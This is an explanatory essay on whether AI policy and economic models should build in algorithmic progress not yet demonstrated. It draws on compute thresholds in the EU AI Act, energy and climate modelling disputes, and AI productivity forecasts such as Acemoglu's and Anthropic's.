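# Should AI policy models assume algorithmic progress that has not happened yet?

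## What it means to build algorithmic progress into a policy model

A policy model is a simplified, usually numerical, description of part of the world that officials and their advisers use to estimate the effects of a law or budget. In artificial intelligence (AI), such models are mainly used to help decide how much computation a developer may use to train a system before special legal duties begin, and to estimate how much AI will add to economic growth. Both calculations look years ahead, and researchers will keep finding better ways to train AI systems during that time. The modeller therefore has to assume something about future algorithms, since leaving out algorithmic progress amounts to assuming that algorithms will stay as they are.

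The problem also arises in law, in the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty, licence or ban applies. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make the model. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), in the law's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning in that total, as well as the main training run.

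Article 51 also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Legislators thus expected the threshold to go out of date, but they did not say how fast. The issue came up within months after the law entered into force. In 2025 the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

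Economic forecasters face the same decision, though it is harder to see in their numbers. The US Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2026), expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads. It assumes a gain of 0.1 percentage point a year, according to Columbia Gorge News, which also quoted former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf as saying he would now assume a bigger boost. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility thought AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage point within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The office called that upper figure highly uncertain, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Both still rest on assumptions about how capable and cheap AI will become, which depends partly on algorithms.

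Every estimate of a policy's effect needs a baseline, the future that the model describes without the policy. Analysts measure the effect as the difference between the baseline and a run of the model that includes the policy, so changing the baseline changes the measured effect even if the policy stays the same. Forecasts of the American economy differ in the policies they assume. CBO's baseline holds tax and spending laws generally unchanged, while the White House (2026), in the economic assumptions behind its 2027 budget, assumed that the Administration's proposals would take effect. It projected average real growth of 3.0 percent a year from 2026 to 2036, against roughly 1.8 percent in most years of the CBO forecasts it used for comparison. The policy assumption may not explain the whole gap, because the two also worked from different dates and perhaps from different views of the economy.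 Analysts modeling AI policy have to make a similar decision about algorithms. They can build a frozen-technology baseline, in which algorithms stay as they were in a chosen year, or let them improve.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress" because better training data may account for most of the gain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits the falling cost of training into hardware progress, which increases the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations a given result takes. Both helped cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93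 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. If a law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations), cheaper chips let more developers reach it, while better algorithms make models trained with that much compute more capable.

An algorithmic gain lets developers reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it both ways. Pilz and colleagues call the two consequences of cheaper training the access effect (more people can train a model of a given capability) and the performance effect (each developer can train a more capable model). A regulator worried about how many people can build a dangerous model has most reason to watch the access effect. A growth forecaster will care more about the performance effect, since it determines what the largest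 developers can sell.

Modellers usually put all this into a single quantity, effective compute:

E(t) = A(t) × C(t)

Here C(t) is the physical training compute at time t, in FLOP, and A(t) is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, when A equals 1. E(t) is the compute that a developer with base-year algorithms would have needed for the same result. If efficiency has tripled since the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25. A developer can also now match a base-year model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of a legal limit that has stayed at 10^25.

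The choice of A soon makes a large difference, because published estimates put its growth at several-fold a year, with wide error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at roughly threefold growth a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

The formula is a simplification that fails in at least two known ways. The first is that it treats A as one number for training runs of every size, but some progress is scale-dependent, meaning that the gain grows with the compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat an older design called the LSTM by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Any value given for A therefore needs to state the size of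 run it applies to.

The other difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then reaches a given capability with far less compute of its own, so A appears to jump. But as Epoch AI points out, if the largest model so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not let another 10^25 FLOP run surpass that model's capabilities. An analyst who mistakes the jump for a general gain in efficiency will expect too much progress at the frontier.

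### Three meanings of "unproven"

Unproven progress is algorithmic progress that nobody has discovered or demonstrated by the time the policy model is run. The term covers three different things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Building algorithmic progress into a policy model can mean assuming that a measured trend will continue. Algorithms have improved every year so far, so a modeller can project the same rate forward, even though nobody can name the methods that will produce next year's gain.

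Building algorithmic progress into a policy model can also mean including extra progress that the policy itself causes. A cap on training compute gives developers a reason to get more out of each permitted operation. A research subsidy may lead to discoveries that would otherwise have come later or not at all. A policy that restricts research can instead slow progress. Trends from years without the policy don't show how large these effects are, so the modeller needs other evidence.

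Building algorithmic progress into a policy model can also mean including a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, distinguishes continued algorithmic progress from the more speculative arrival of a new and dramatically more compute-efficient paradigm, but acknowledges a spectrum between them. Energy modellers have long handled such cases with a "backstop technology", an energy source that becomes available in the model only after a set date and takes over once it can compete on price. The classic example was the plutonium breeder reactor. Sue Wing (2006), in *Representing induced technological change in models for climate policy analysis*, notes that modellers have to use their judgement to set the date and the cost, and that both are less certain for technologies that are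 more radical or further off.

Trends and breakthroughs are harder to separate in the historical record than these definitions suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, and the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which gave models more training data relative to their size. Both produced larger gains as training runs grew. If that is right, a smooth curve through those years reflects two discoveries and a great deal of scaling, and extending it assumes more of one or the other. The result calls for some caution because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

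### How progress enters a model

Exogenous progress follows a fixed path over time, whatever anyone in the model does. Energy models typically represent it with a parameter called autonomous energy efficiency improvement. Sue Wing traces its first documented use to a 1985 model by Edmonds and Reilly and finds that values cluster around 1 percent a year. At that rate, the modeller assumes that each year's new refrigerators need 1 percent less electricity than the last year's, whether electricity is cheap or expensive. The method is simple and transparent, but no policy in the model can speed up or slow down the improvement.

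Learning by doing is the fall in a technology's cost as cumulative production or use grows. The economist Kenneth Arrow formalized the idea in 1962. Solar panel manufacturers, for example, learn from each batch how to make the next one more cheaply, so a subsidy that raises sales today also lowers the price of later panels. Such progress is endogenous, meaning it depends on quantities inside the model.

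Induced innovation is innovation aimed at using less of an input that has become more expensive or scarcer. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention". When electricity prices rise, for example, engineers work harder on air conditioners that use less of it. The evidence from household appliances is mixed. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* found that technological change cut the total cost of buying and running air conditioning by half and that of water heating by about a fifth, yet the overall rate of innovation appeared not to depend on energy prices or regulations. Prices and standards did influence how energy-efficient the models on sale became. Much of the improvement would have come anyway, and a modeller who assumed only induced innovation, or only progress independent of prices and standards, would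 have missed part of it.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model, which links the economy to a technical system, in this case AI development. In *GATE*, algorithmic efficiency rises with spending on software research, which in turn depends on how the economy grows.

### Why energy is the comparison, and where it strains

Energy and climate modellers have argued over these choices for four decades. Their projections often run to 2100, and over that span technology assumptions can outweigh almost everything else. *Technological change in no-climate policy (reference) scenarios* (2007), from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, describes a family of scenarios with similar economies, populations and demand for energy services. Their cumulative emissions from 1990 to 2100 ranged from 1,038 to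 2,128 billion tonnes of carbon, depending on which technologies the modellers assumed would develop. Other researchers held technology at its 1990 level to measure how much progress an ordinary baseline already contained, and found that this built-in progress was the dominant influence on projected emissions.

Policy in this field also changes technology, so the assumption about progress can determine what a model recommends. Sue Wing explains that a model will tend to favour waiting if abatement gets cheaper by itself, but will favour acting now if early action makes it cheaper. Many of the old forecasts covered years that have now passed, so anyone can check how accurate they were. AI forecasts do not yet have a comparable record.

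The comparison with energy technology is limited partly because people can copy an algorithm at almost no cost, while energy technology has to be built. US patents on energy technology surged after the first oil price shock of the 1970s, but Sue Wing shows that the energy intensity of the economy began to fall only after many more years of high prices, because firms had to work the inventions into their equipment. A developer, by contrast, can use a better training method in its next training run. In *GATE*, likewise, a software gain raises the output of every chip already in place, whereas a hardware gain helps only with new chips. Developers can only copy a method they know, though, and Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep some advances to themselves, so progress may still take time to spread.

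The other difference is that the progress may be unwelcome to the regulator. A government setting a carbon target has no reason to mind if solar panels turn out cheaper than forecast, but one relying on a compute threshold does mind if dangerous models turn out cheaper to train. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict algorithmic research outright. It would also begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100 chips, and it keeps its limits low partly as "a buffer against algorithmic progress". A cautious climate planner assumes little unproven progress, to avoid counting on savings that never come, whereas a cautious regulator of training compute would assume a lot. A finance ministry that hopes to collect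 taxes on AI-driven growth would, like the climate planner, be cautious to assume little.

Analysts can take four approaches to future algorithmic progress. The strictest is to include only algorithms that somebody has demonstrated by the time the model is run, so that no rule or budget depends on discoveries nobody has made. Others would project the measured trend, arguing that zero progress is also a forecast, and one inconsistent with past progress. Modellers in the tradition of induced innovation want progress to respond to investment and policy, because any fixed path leaves out the policy's effect on progress. A fourth group would test each policy over a range of rates rather than choosing one path, looking for rules that still work if progress turns out much slower or much faster than anyone's best guess.

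## The case for counting only demonstrated algorithms

A modeller can count only demonstrated algorithms without believing that research will stop, and can add later discoveries once they happen. The argument for doing so is that a policy can rely more safely on methods that can be checked. Anyone with enough chips can check a demonstrated method by repeating the training run, counting the FLOPs and comparing the result with the claim. Nobody can do that for a method that researchers may find in 2029, so any figure for it depends on the judgement of whoever picked it, and that person may have reasons to want it high. An official who wants to postpone an unpopular decision can then cite the figure as proof that technology will solve the problem.

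Energy and climate researchers have made this case in the most detail, first about ordinary efficiency gains and then about a technology that hardly existed.

### How much progress a baseline can hide

The IPCC's reference scenarios describe the century without climate policy. Governments read the gap between such a scenario and a safe path for emissions as the job that policy has to do, so any technical progress inside the scenario makes the job look smaller. Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, set out to measure that progress. They started from the four quantities on which the IPCC's modellers build their scenarios:

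emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

Technology enters through the last two terms, energy intensity and carbon intensity. Pielke and colleagues built a frozen-technology baseline, in which population and income grow but technology stays at its 1990 level. Emissions in this baseline rise much further than in the IPCC's scenarios. The researchers then split the gap between the baseline and a path that would hold carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million. One part was the reduction that falling intensities in an IPCC scenario would deliver, and the rest was left for climate policy.

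In the median scenario, the world had to avoid emitting 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. The scenario already assumed enough progress to avoid 77 percent of that, about 1,550 billion tonnes, which left roughly 460 billion for policy. Across the scenarios, the assumed share ranged from 57 to 96 percent. The IPCC discussed these assumed reductions briefly in its 2007 report but not in the summary for policymakers.

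Data from the early 2000s made Pielke and colleagues doubt that the progress would happen by itself. Every IPCC scenario projected that energy intensity would fall between 2000 and 2010, but it rose in the first years of the decade, as did carbon intensity. One estimate put the growth of China's emissions at 11 to 13 percent a year, while the scenarios projected growth of 2.6 to 4.8 percent a year for Asia. They concluded that the IPCC was playing "a risky game" by expecting spontaneous advances in technology to achieve most of the emissions reductions.

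The 77 percent covers more than unproven technology, because a frozen baseline leaves out everything the modellers expected to improve without climate policy. By the paper's own estimate, about a fifth of the fall in energy intensity could come from economies moving out of manufacturing and into services, which requires no invention. Some of the rest would come from people buying efficient equipment already on the market. Only part of the 77 percent therefore depended on technology that was undiscovered in 2008. AI modellers could easily make the same mistake of treating all expected improvement as undiscovered. A model that counts only demonstrated algorithms should still let known methods spread from the developers who have them to those who do not. Freezing the average developer's efficiency would be a stricter assumption and harder to defend.

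*Nature* printed five letters in reply. Edenhofer, Hare and colleagues, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objected that there was almost no chance of technology standing still. Energy intensity had fallen by 1.1 percent a year over the previous thirty years, faster than the 0.6 percent they reported for three-quarters of the scenarios the IPCC had assessed. They added that progress had slowed for short periods before and then caught up. They also thought that a policymaker who assumed no improvement could not properly study how high fossil fuel prices would change technology.

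The ecologist Christopher Field took a position between the two. In his letter *Energy assumptions were reasonable at the time, but not now* (2008), he said the IPCC's modellers had been right to extend a steady trend, but that the trend had broken around 2000. He did not claim to know whether the break would last. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil largely agreed with Pielke and colleagues but thought the situation was even worse, and in *Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales* (2008) he dismissed all century-long scenarios.

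Joseph Romm, of the think tank Center for American Progress, objected to the word "spontaneous". Expanding on his letter in Grist, he pointed out that the IPCC's terms of reference barred scenario writers from including climate policies but let them include other policies with the same effect. In the scenario called B1, governments fund research, build compact cities and push for energy sources to replace fossil fuels, and warming stays close to 2°C. Romm concluded that policy drives the progress, whatever the scenario writers called it. He is right about B1, but this weakens the case made by Pielke and colleagues less than he supposed. A government that treats such a baseline as what will happen without further effort is counting on laws that have not been passed as well as technology that has not been developed.

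The economists Richels, Tol and Yohe accepted in a letter that an overly optimistic baseline makes the cost of cutting emissions look too low. They thought experts knew this but the public probably did not, which might explain why some politicians believed existing technology could cut emissions at almost no cost. They proposed revisiting the scenarios every five to ten years and separating improvements that happened on their own from those caused by policy.

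### Planning around a technology that barely exists

Unlike the efficiency gains in the 2008 dispute, carbon removal had no long record behind it. By 2016 most of the modelled paths that kept warming to 2°C, and all of those that kept it to 1.5°C, relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which operators would grow plants, burn them for electricity and bury the carbon dioxide underground. Tim Kruger, Oliver Geden and Steve Rayner noted in an essay for the Oxford Martin School that engineers had demonstrated each step separately but had built only a few small plants that combined them. The modellers had assumed 600 to 800 billion tonnes of removal, equal to 15 to 20 years of the world's emissions at the time.

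In *The trouble with negative emissions* (*Science*, 2016), the climate researchers Anderson and Peters explained how climate scenarios came to include so much of an undeveloped technology. The integrated assessment models behind these scenarios look for the cheapest way to meet a temperature target over the whole century. They assume perfect foresight, meaning they treat the future cost and availability of each technology as known from the start. They also discount future costs, so a cost counts for less the later it falls. At a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, a $100 bill due in fifty years counts as about $9 today. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will certainly be possible for $100 in fifty years, the cheapest plan leaves out every emissions cut that costs more than about $9 a tonne now. If removal at that price is uncertain, the case for waiting is much weaker.

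Anderson and Peters concluded that governments should plan as if carbon removal will not work at large scale, while supporting research on it and deployment if it proved effective. They reasoned that if governments cut emissions early and removal then succeeds, they can aim for a lower temperature, but if they wait and removal fails, people in later decades will live with warming they cannot undo.

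Kruger and colleagues reached a similar rule from scientific standards. They would exclude carbon removal from the scenarios that inform policymakers "unless and until" sufficient evidence supports it, and then include it only on a demonstrably realistic scale. Modellers could still explore it in thought experiments. The essay also describes the pressure behind wishful numbers. Some defenders of carbon removal argued that without it the targets would look hopeless and people would give up. A modeller who accepts that argument starts with the target and adds as much unproven technology as is needed to reach it, so the amount depends on how ambitious the target is and is poor evidence of what the technology can do.

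Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied in *Science*, in an exchange reprinted by Geoengineering Monitor (2016), a website critical of such technologies. They said that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed other measures. Countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes that others will do the work, they argued, and ruling out removal would not change that. Removal might even suffer less from this problem, since it requires money but no change in people's behaviour. They compared it to a life preserver, which may not save a drowning person but is still worth throwing.

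Anderson and Peters replied that scenarios without carbon removal burn considerably less fossil fuel, and that leaving removal out would make the gap between governments' pledges and the Paris Agreement's requirements much larger. In their version of the analogy, someone is about to jump into a torrent, and people on the bank tell him they may be able to save him with equipment nobody has built.

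Their evidence shows that the assumption changes the recommended timetable of cuts, but not that any government cut less because of it, which was Lackner's point. The first finding is enough to judge a model, since officials consult models for their recommendations. The claim that assuming future progress excuses delay in practice is plausible but largely unproven.

### The same caution in an economic forecast

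The best-known AI forecast built on demonstrated gains comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated the combined effect of AI's measured effects on particular tasks.

He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If AI cuts the cost of certain tasks, total productivity rises by roughly the share of the economy those tasks represent multiplied by the average saving. The measure here is total factor productivity, or TFP, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation has four steps:

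1. AI could affect about 20 percent of American work, weighted by wages. Acemoglu took the underlying ratings of tasks from Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms could profitably use AI for about 23 percent of that work within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. That leaves 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on a task, the average from two experimental studies published in 2023. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, the saving in total cost is 14.4 percent.
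4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over the whole ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

Acemoglu then argued that even this was probably too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is clear and context matters little. He estimated that at most 73 percent of the affected tasks are of this kind and assumed that AI saves only a quarter as much on the harder ones, which lowers the total to 0.53 percent. An earlier draft, which many commentators still quote, had 0.71 and 0.55 percent for the two estimates.

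Acemoglu's list of affected tasks allowed for some improvement in AI tools, and he reported that further falls in the cost of processors, or larger savings of the kind found in one programming experiment, would raise his estimate to about 0.9 percent. But he kept the saving per task at the level found in experiments. He left out the possibility that AI changes how science works, because he thought large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years. He could not rule out a sudden transformation of the economy, but he saw no evidence for it. He defended the method on the grounds that it requires anyone who forecasts a large gain to say which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

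That discipline has some value, since a reader can change one number and see what follows. It also shows how much the result depends on its inputs. If better algorithms doubled both the share of work that firms can profitably hand to AI and the saving on each task, the formula would give about 2.6 percent, four times as much.

Critics objected to Acemoglu's omissions as well as his inputs. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that much of the benefit would come from new products and from weak firms closing, and that the gains look small because the paper assumes AI will do nothing new. He also thought it misleading to leave out better science if its benefits arrive in, say, years ten to fifteen. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argued that the paper dismisses, without good evidence, improvements to tasks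 that machines already do. Its examples include a better algorithm that improves Google's search results on the same computing budget, which is close to the kind of progress at issue here.

The sharpest challenge came from rerunning the calculation with newer data. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the same theorem. Claude, the company's own model, estimated how long the work in 100,000 real conversations would take with and without AI, and the average time saving was about 80 percent. If the whole economy adopted the models of late 2025 over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year and TFP by about 1.1 percent.

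| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on savings | Two studies published in 2023 | Claude's estimates from 100,000 conversations |
| Average saving per task | 27% of labour cost | About 80% of time |
| Use after ten years | 23% of affected work | Every task observed in the sample |
| Rise in TFP | At most 0.66% over ten years | About 1.1% a year |
| Assumed future improvement in AI | Little | None |

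The blog analysis *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the entire difference to the gain per task, which seems too simple because Anthropic also assumed that everyone would use AI for every task it had observed. Acemoglu kept only 23 percent of the affected work, which alone could explain a factor of about four. Anthropic's figure has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic sells the product it was assessing, and its estimates leave out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work outside the conversation. Controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings, from 14 to 56 percent, and at least one found that AI slowed people down. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, Anthropic later reduced the 1.8 points to about 1.0 after allowing for tasks the model does not complete reliably.

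Even so, the reply that Acemoglu measured the AI of 2023 has force. His method calls for counting what researchers have demonstrated, and by the end of 2025 they had demonstrated more. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he still put the ten-year gain at roughly 0.55 percent, and said that really large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Perhaps his doubts about adoption and hard tasks justify keeping the number. But a modeller who excludes unproven progress must update the forecast whenever someone proves more, and one who keeps 2023 inputs for years has not done so, even if those inputs were right at first.

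### Using a frozen baseline as a yardstick

Several of these disputes confuse two uses of a frozen baseline, forecasting and measurement. Pielke and colleagues used 1990 technology as a fixed point from which to measure how much improvement other people's scenarios contained. They did not predict that the world would still be running on that technology in 2100. Edenhofer and colleagues were correct that technology will not stand still, but their objection would apply only if the baseline were a forecast.

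Modellers can take the same measurement for AI with the formula E = A × C, where E is effective compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical training compute. If C grows fourfold a year and A grows threefold, effective compute rises about 250,000-fold in five years. If A stays at 1, it rises 1,024-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 44 percent of the projected growth comes from algorithms that nobody had when the model was run. This is the AI counterpart of the 77 percent, and publishing it lets readers see how much of the forecast depends on such algorithms. These growth rates are only an example. The calculation works for any pair and does not require anyone to believe that A will stay at 1.

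An estimate based only on demonstrated savings can mislead when read as a forecast. Anthropic said its estimate "isn't a prediction of the future" and suggested that it might be an approximate lower bound as models improve. Acemoglu, who also held the saving per task constant, presented his results as predictions for the next ten years and called 0.66 percent an upper bound. The method alone cannot justify both labels. If AI improves while firms adopt it, assuming a constant saving per task lowers the estimate. If firms adopt it slowly, or the first experiments picked unusually suitable tasks, the estimate may still be too high. Whether the total is an upper or lower bound depends on which of these effects is larger, and the experiments from 2023 cannot settle that.

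### When caution means assuming more progress

Pielke and colleagues, like Anderson and Peters, warned against assuming progress that would have made the problem easier, so leaving it out gave the safer plan. With a compute threshold, leaving progress out gives the riskier plan, because better algorithms weaken the limit.

A regulator might set a limit at 10^25 FLOP because, with current methods, dangerous capabilities appear at about that point. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can reach the same capabilities three years later with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the limit. A regulator who counts only today's algorithms is therefore making the optimistic assumption that researchers will stop finding improvements.

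Anderson and Peters' reasoning about errors applies here in reverse. If a regulator assumes fast progress and it turns out slow, the rule covers some developers who posed little danger, and the regulator can raise the limit later. If a regulator assumes no progress and it turns out fast, people may train and release dangerous models that the rule doesn't cover, and nobody can recall a model once copies of its trained parameters are on other people's computers. But a limit set too low imposes costs on universities and small firms, and a regulator who keeps lowering it may lose the political support that the rule needs.

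Assuming generous progress in future technology lets a government put off cutting emissions, whereas in AI policy the assumption that invites delay is that algorithms will not improve. An official who expects a compute threshold to hold has less reason to develop other safeguards, such as testing what finished models can do. Wishful thinking also favors low estimates of progress in AI, rather than high ones as in climate policy, because anyone who wants the threshold to last has a motive to estimate low.

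Nobody can verify progress that hasn't happened yet, whether assuming a fast rate makes the problem look harder, as in AI policy, or easier, as in climate policy. A regulator who picks an alarming rate has no better evidence for it than a climate modeller who picks a comforting one.

Which economic forecast is cautious depends on the decision it informs. A finance ministry is safer assuming little progress, but a labour ministry deciding how large an unemployment fund to build is safer assuming more. Acemoglu told Fortune that if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs, history suggests there would be a danger of revolution. An official preparing for that outcome would be reckless to plan only around the modest gains Acemoglu expects.

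The rule from energy planning that also applies to AI is that a plan should not depend on unproven progress that would help it succeed. This is narrower than a ban on assuming any unproven progress. A climate planner or a treasury can follow the rule by leaving such progress out, but the regulator of a compute threshold has to assume some, and caution alone does not determine how much.

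## The case for projecting the measured trend

The simplest way to decide how much progress to assume is to measure how fast algorithms have improved and extend that rate. If the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by two-thirds a year, the modeller assumes it will keep falling by two-thirds every year. Supporters argue that the record is a better guide than an assumption that progress stops when the model is run. Energy modellers have used this method since the 1980s, so critics have had decades to look for its weaknesses.

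### The constant rate in energy models

The autonomous energy efficiency improvement, or AEEI, is the yearly rate at which energy use per unit of output falls while energy prices stay the same. Economic models calculate output from labour, capital and energy using a formula called a production function, and modellers lower the energy it requires by a fixed percentage each year. According to Sue Wing, Edmonds and Reilly justified their 1985 version on the historical grounds that economies had used less energy per dollar of output as they developed. Later modellers mostly used rates near 1 percent a year, and the IPCC's *Assumptions about Technology Options* gives a range of 0.4 to 1.5 percent.

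These rates look alike over a decade and very different over a century, because they compound. At an improvement of r a year, an economy needs (1 − r)^t of its original energy per unit of output after t years:

| Yearly improvement | Energy per unit of output after 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1.5% | 86% | 22% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |

If energy use per unit of output falls by 0.5 percent a year rather than 1 percent, it is about 1.7 times as high after a century. Neither rate is unusual. The IPCC reported that some analysts wanted a rate of 2 percent or more because they thought the mere existence of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would speed up the spread of efficient equipment. If a modeller then used that baseline to estimate the cost of the same treaty, the baseline would already include part of the treaty's effect, and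 that part would appear to cost nothing.

### The same method for AI

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast of when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its researchers estimated how much compute training such a system would take with 2023 algorithms. They then projected physical compute from trends in investment and chip prices, and multiplied it by an algorithmic factor that grows at a constant yearly rate until it nears a ceiling. Their starting point for that rate was computer vision, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen about 2.5-fold a year. The forecast date is the first year in which the multiplied compute exceeds the estimated requirement.

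The researchers ran the model many times, drawing new values for the uncertain numbers each time, and got a 57 percent chance by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. They described this as the output of an extrapolative model, separate from their considered views. They said the closest earlier work was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors forecast.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so effective compute becomes 10 billion times larger in ten years. Without the rounding, it would become about 32 billion times larger. Replacing the 3 with 6, the rate they cite from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, would multiply the ten-year figure by 1,024.

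The method is therefore much more sensitive to the assumed rate in AI than in energy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year for growth in algorithmic efficiency. Forecasts at opposite ends of that range differ by a factor of three after one year and 243 after five. Energy forecasts at opposite ends of the IPCC's range take a century to differ by a factor of three.

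Barnett thinks continued progress may require lowering a compute threshold each year. A regulator could use the same arithmetic to do this on a schedule announced in advance. But the estimates of progress he cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold after two years would be about 1.1 × 10^24 at the lower rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the higher one.

### Zero is also a rate

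Assuming that algorithms will stop improving is also a forecast, and it needs as much evidence as any other. Edmonds, Roop and Scott (2000) make the general point in *Technology and the economics of climate change policy* that every projection of technology is an assumption. In one estimate they report, keeping carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million would cost 2.73 percent of world GDP with static technology, but 0.47 percent with the technology the IPCC expected.

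Assuming zero progress worked badly in energy models. Sue Wing and Eckaus explain in *The Decline in U.S. Energy Intensity* (2005) that the usual production functions tend to preserve the starting ratio of energy to output and the starting mix of industries. Without a yearly correction, the models project energy use in the 21st century that modellers and policymakers find implausibly high.

The historical record provides a rough test. American energy use per dollar of GDP fell by 58 percent from 1950 to 2011, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. energy intensity projected to continue its steady decline through 2040* (2013). A forecaster in 1950 who assumed no improvement would have overestimated energy use per dollar in 2011 by a factor of 2.4. One who assumed 1 percent improvement a year would have overestimated it by about 29 percent. The test somewhat overstates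 both errors because the 58 percent includes responses to high oil prices, which an autonomous energy efficiency improvement (AEEI) rate leaves out.

The evidence against assuming zero progress is stronger for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months for language models and every 9 months for image classification. The image estimate is less certain, and its interval extends to a halving time of 25 months. Even at that pace, the compute needed would fall more than fivefold in five years. This is a good argument against forecasting no progress, but not against using a no-progress baseline only for comparison.

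Modellers who project a trend also don't have to predict which technologies will succeed. Many energy modellers once counted on the Alcoa process, an energy-saving way of making aluminium, but researchers abandoned it after nearly 20 years of work, as Edmonds and colleagues recount. A projection based only on the industry's average rate of improvement would not have depended on that particular process.

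Steady improvement also has many precedents. Compute per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades, by the figures Genewein and colleagues use. The costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have fallen by close to 10 percent a year for several decades. Because of trends like these, forecasters backtest the general form of Moore's law, which assumes a constant yearly gain, against Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. But coal, oil and gas cost about as much today, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago. The pattern of steady improvement holds among technologies that were already improving, and the record for AI algorithms covers little more than a decade.

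Whether the AI trend deserves the same confidence depends partly on what produced it. Löschel's survey of climate models, *Technological Change in Economic Models of Environmental Policy*, explains that a constant rate of autonomous energy efficiency improvement (AEEI) suits a field where progress comes from many minor improvements drawn from a slowly growing pool of knowledge. Genewein and colleagues think algorithms are such a field, and if they are right, a few failures would hardly change the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead traced most of its estimated gain to two discoveries, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. If most progress comes from such discoveries, next year's rate depends on whether somebody makes another.

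### How easily one number can be checked

Supporters also like the constant rate because readers can see it and replace it. Epoch AI changed the algorithmic rate in its forecast twice in 2023, first replacing a poll of its own researchers with measurements from computer vision, then raising the range. Each time, it published the old range so that readers could see the change.

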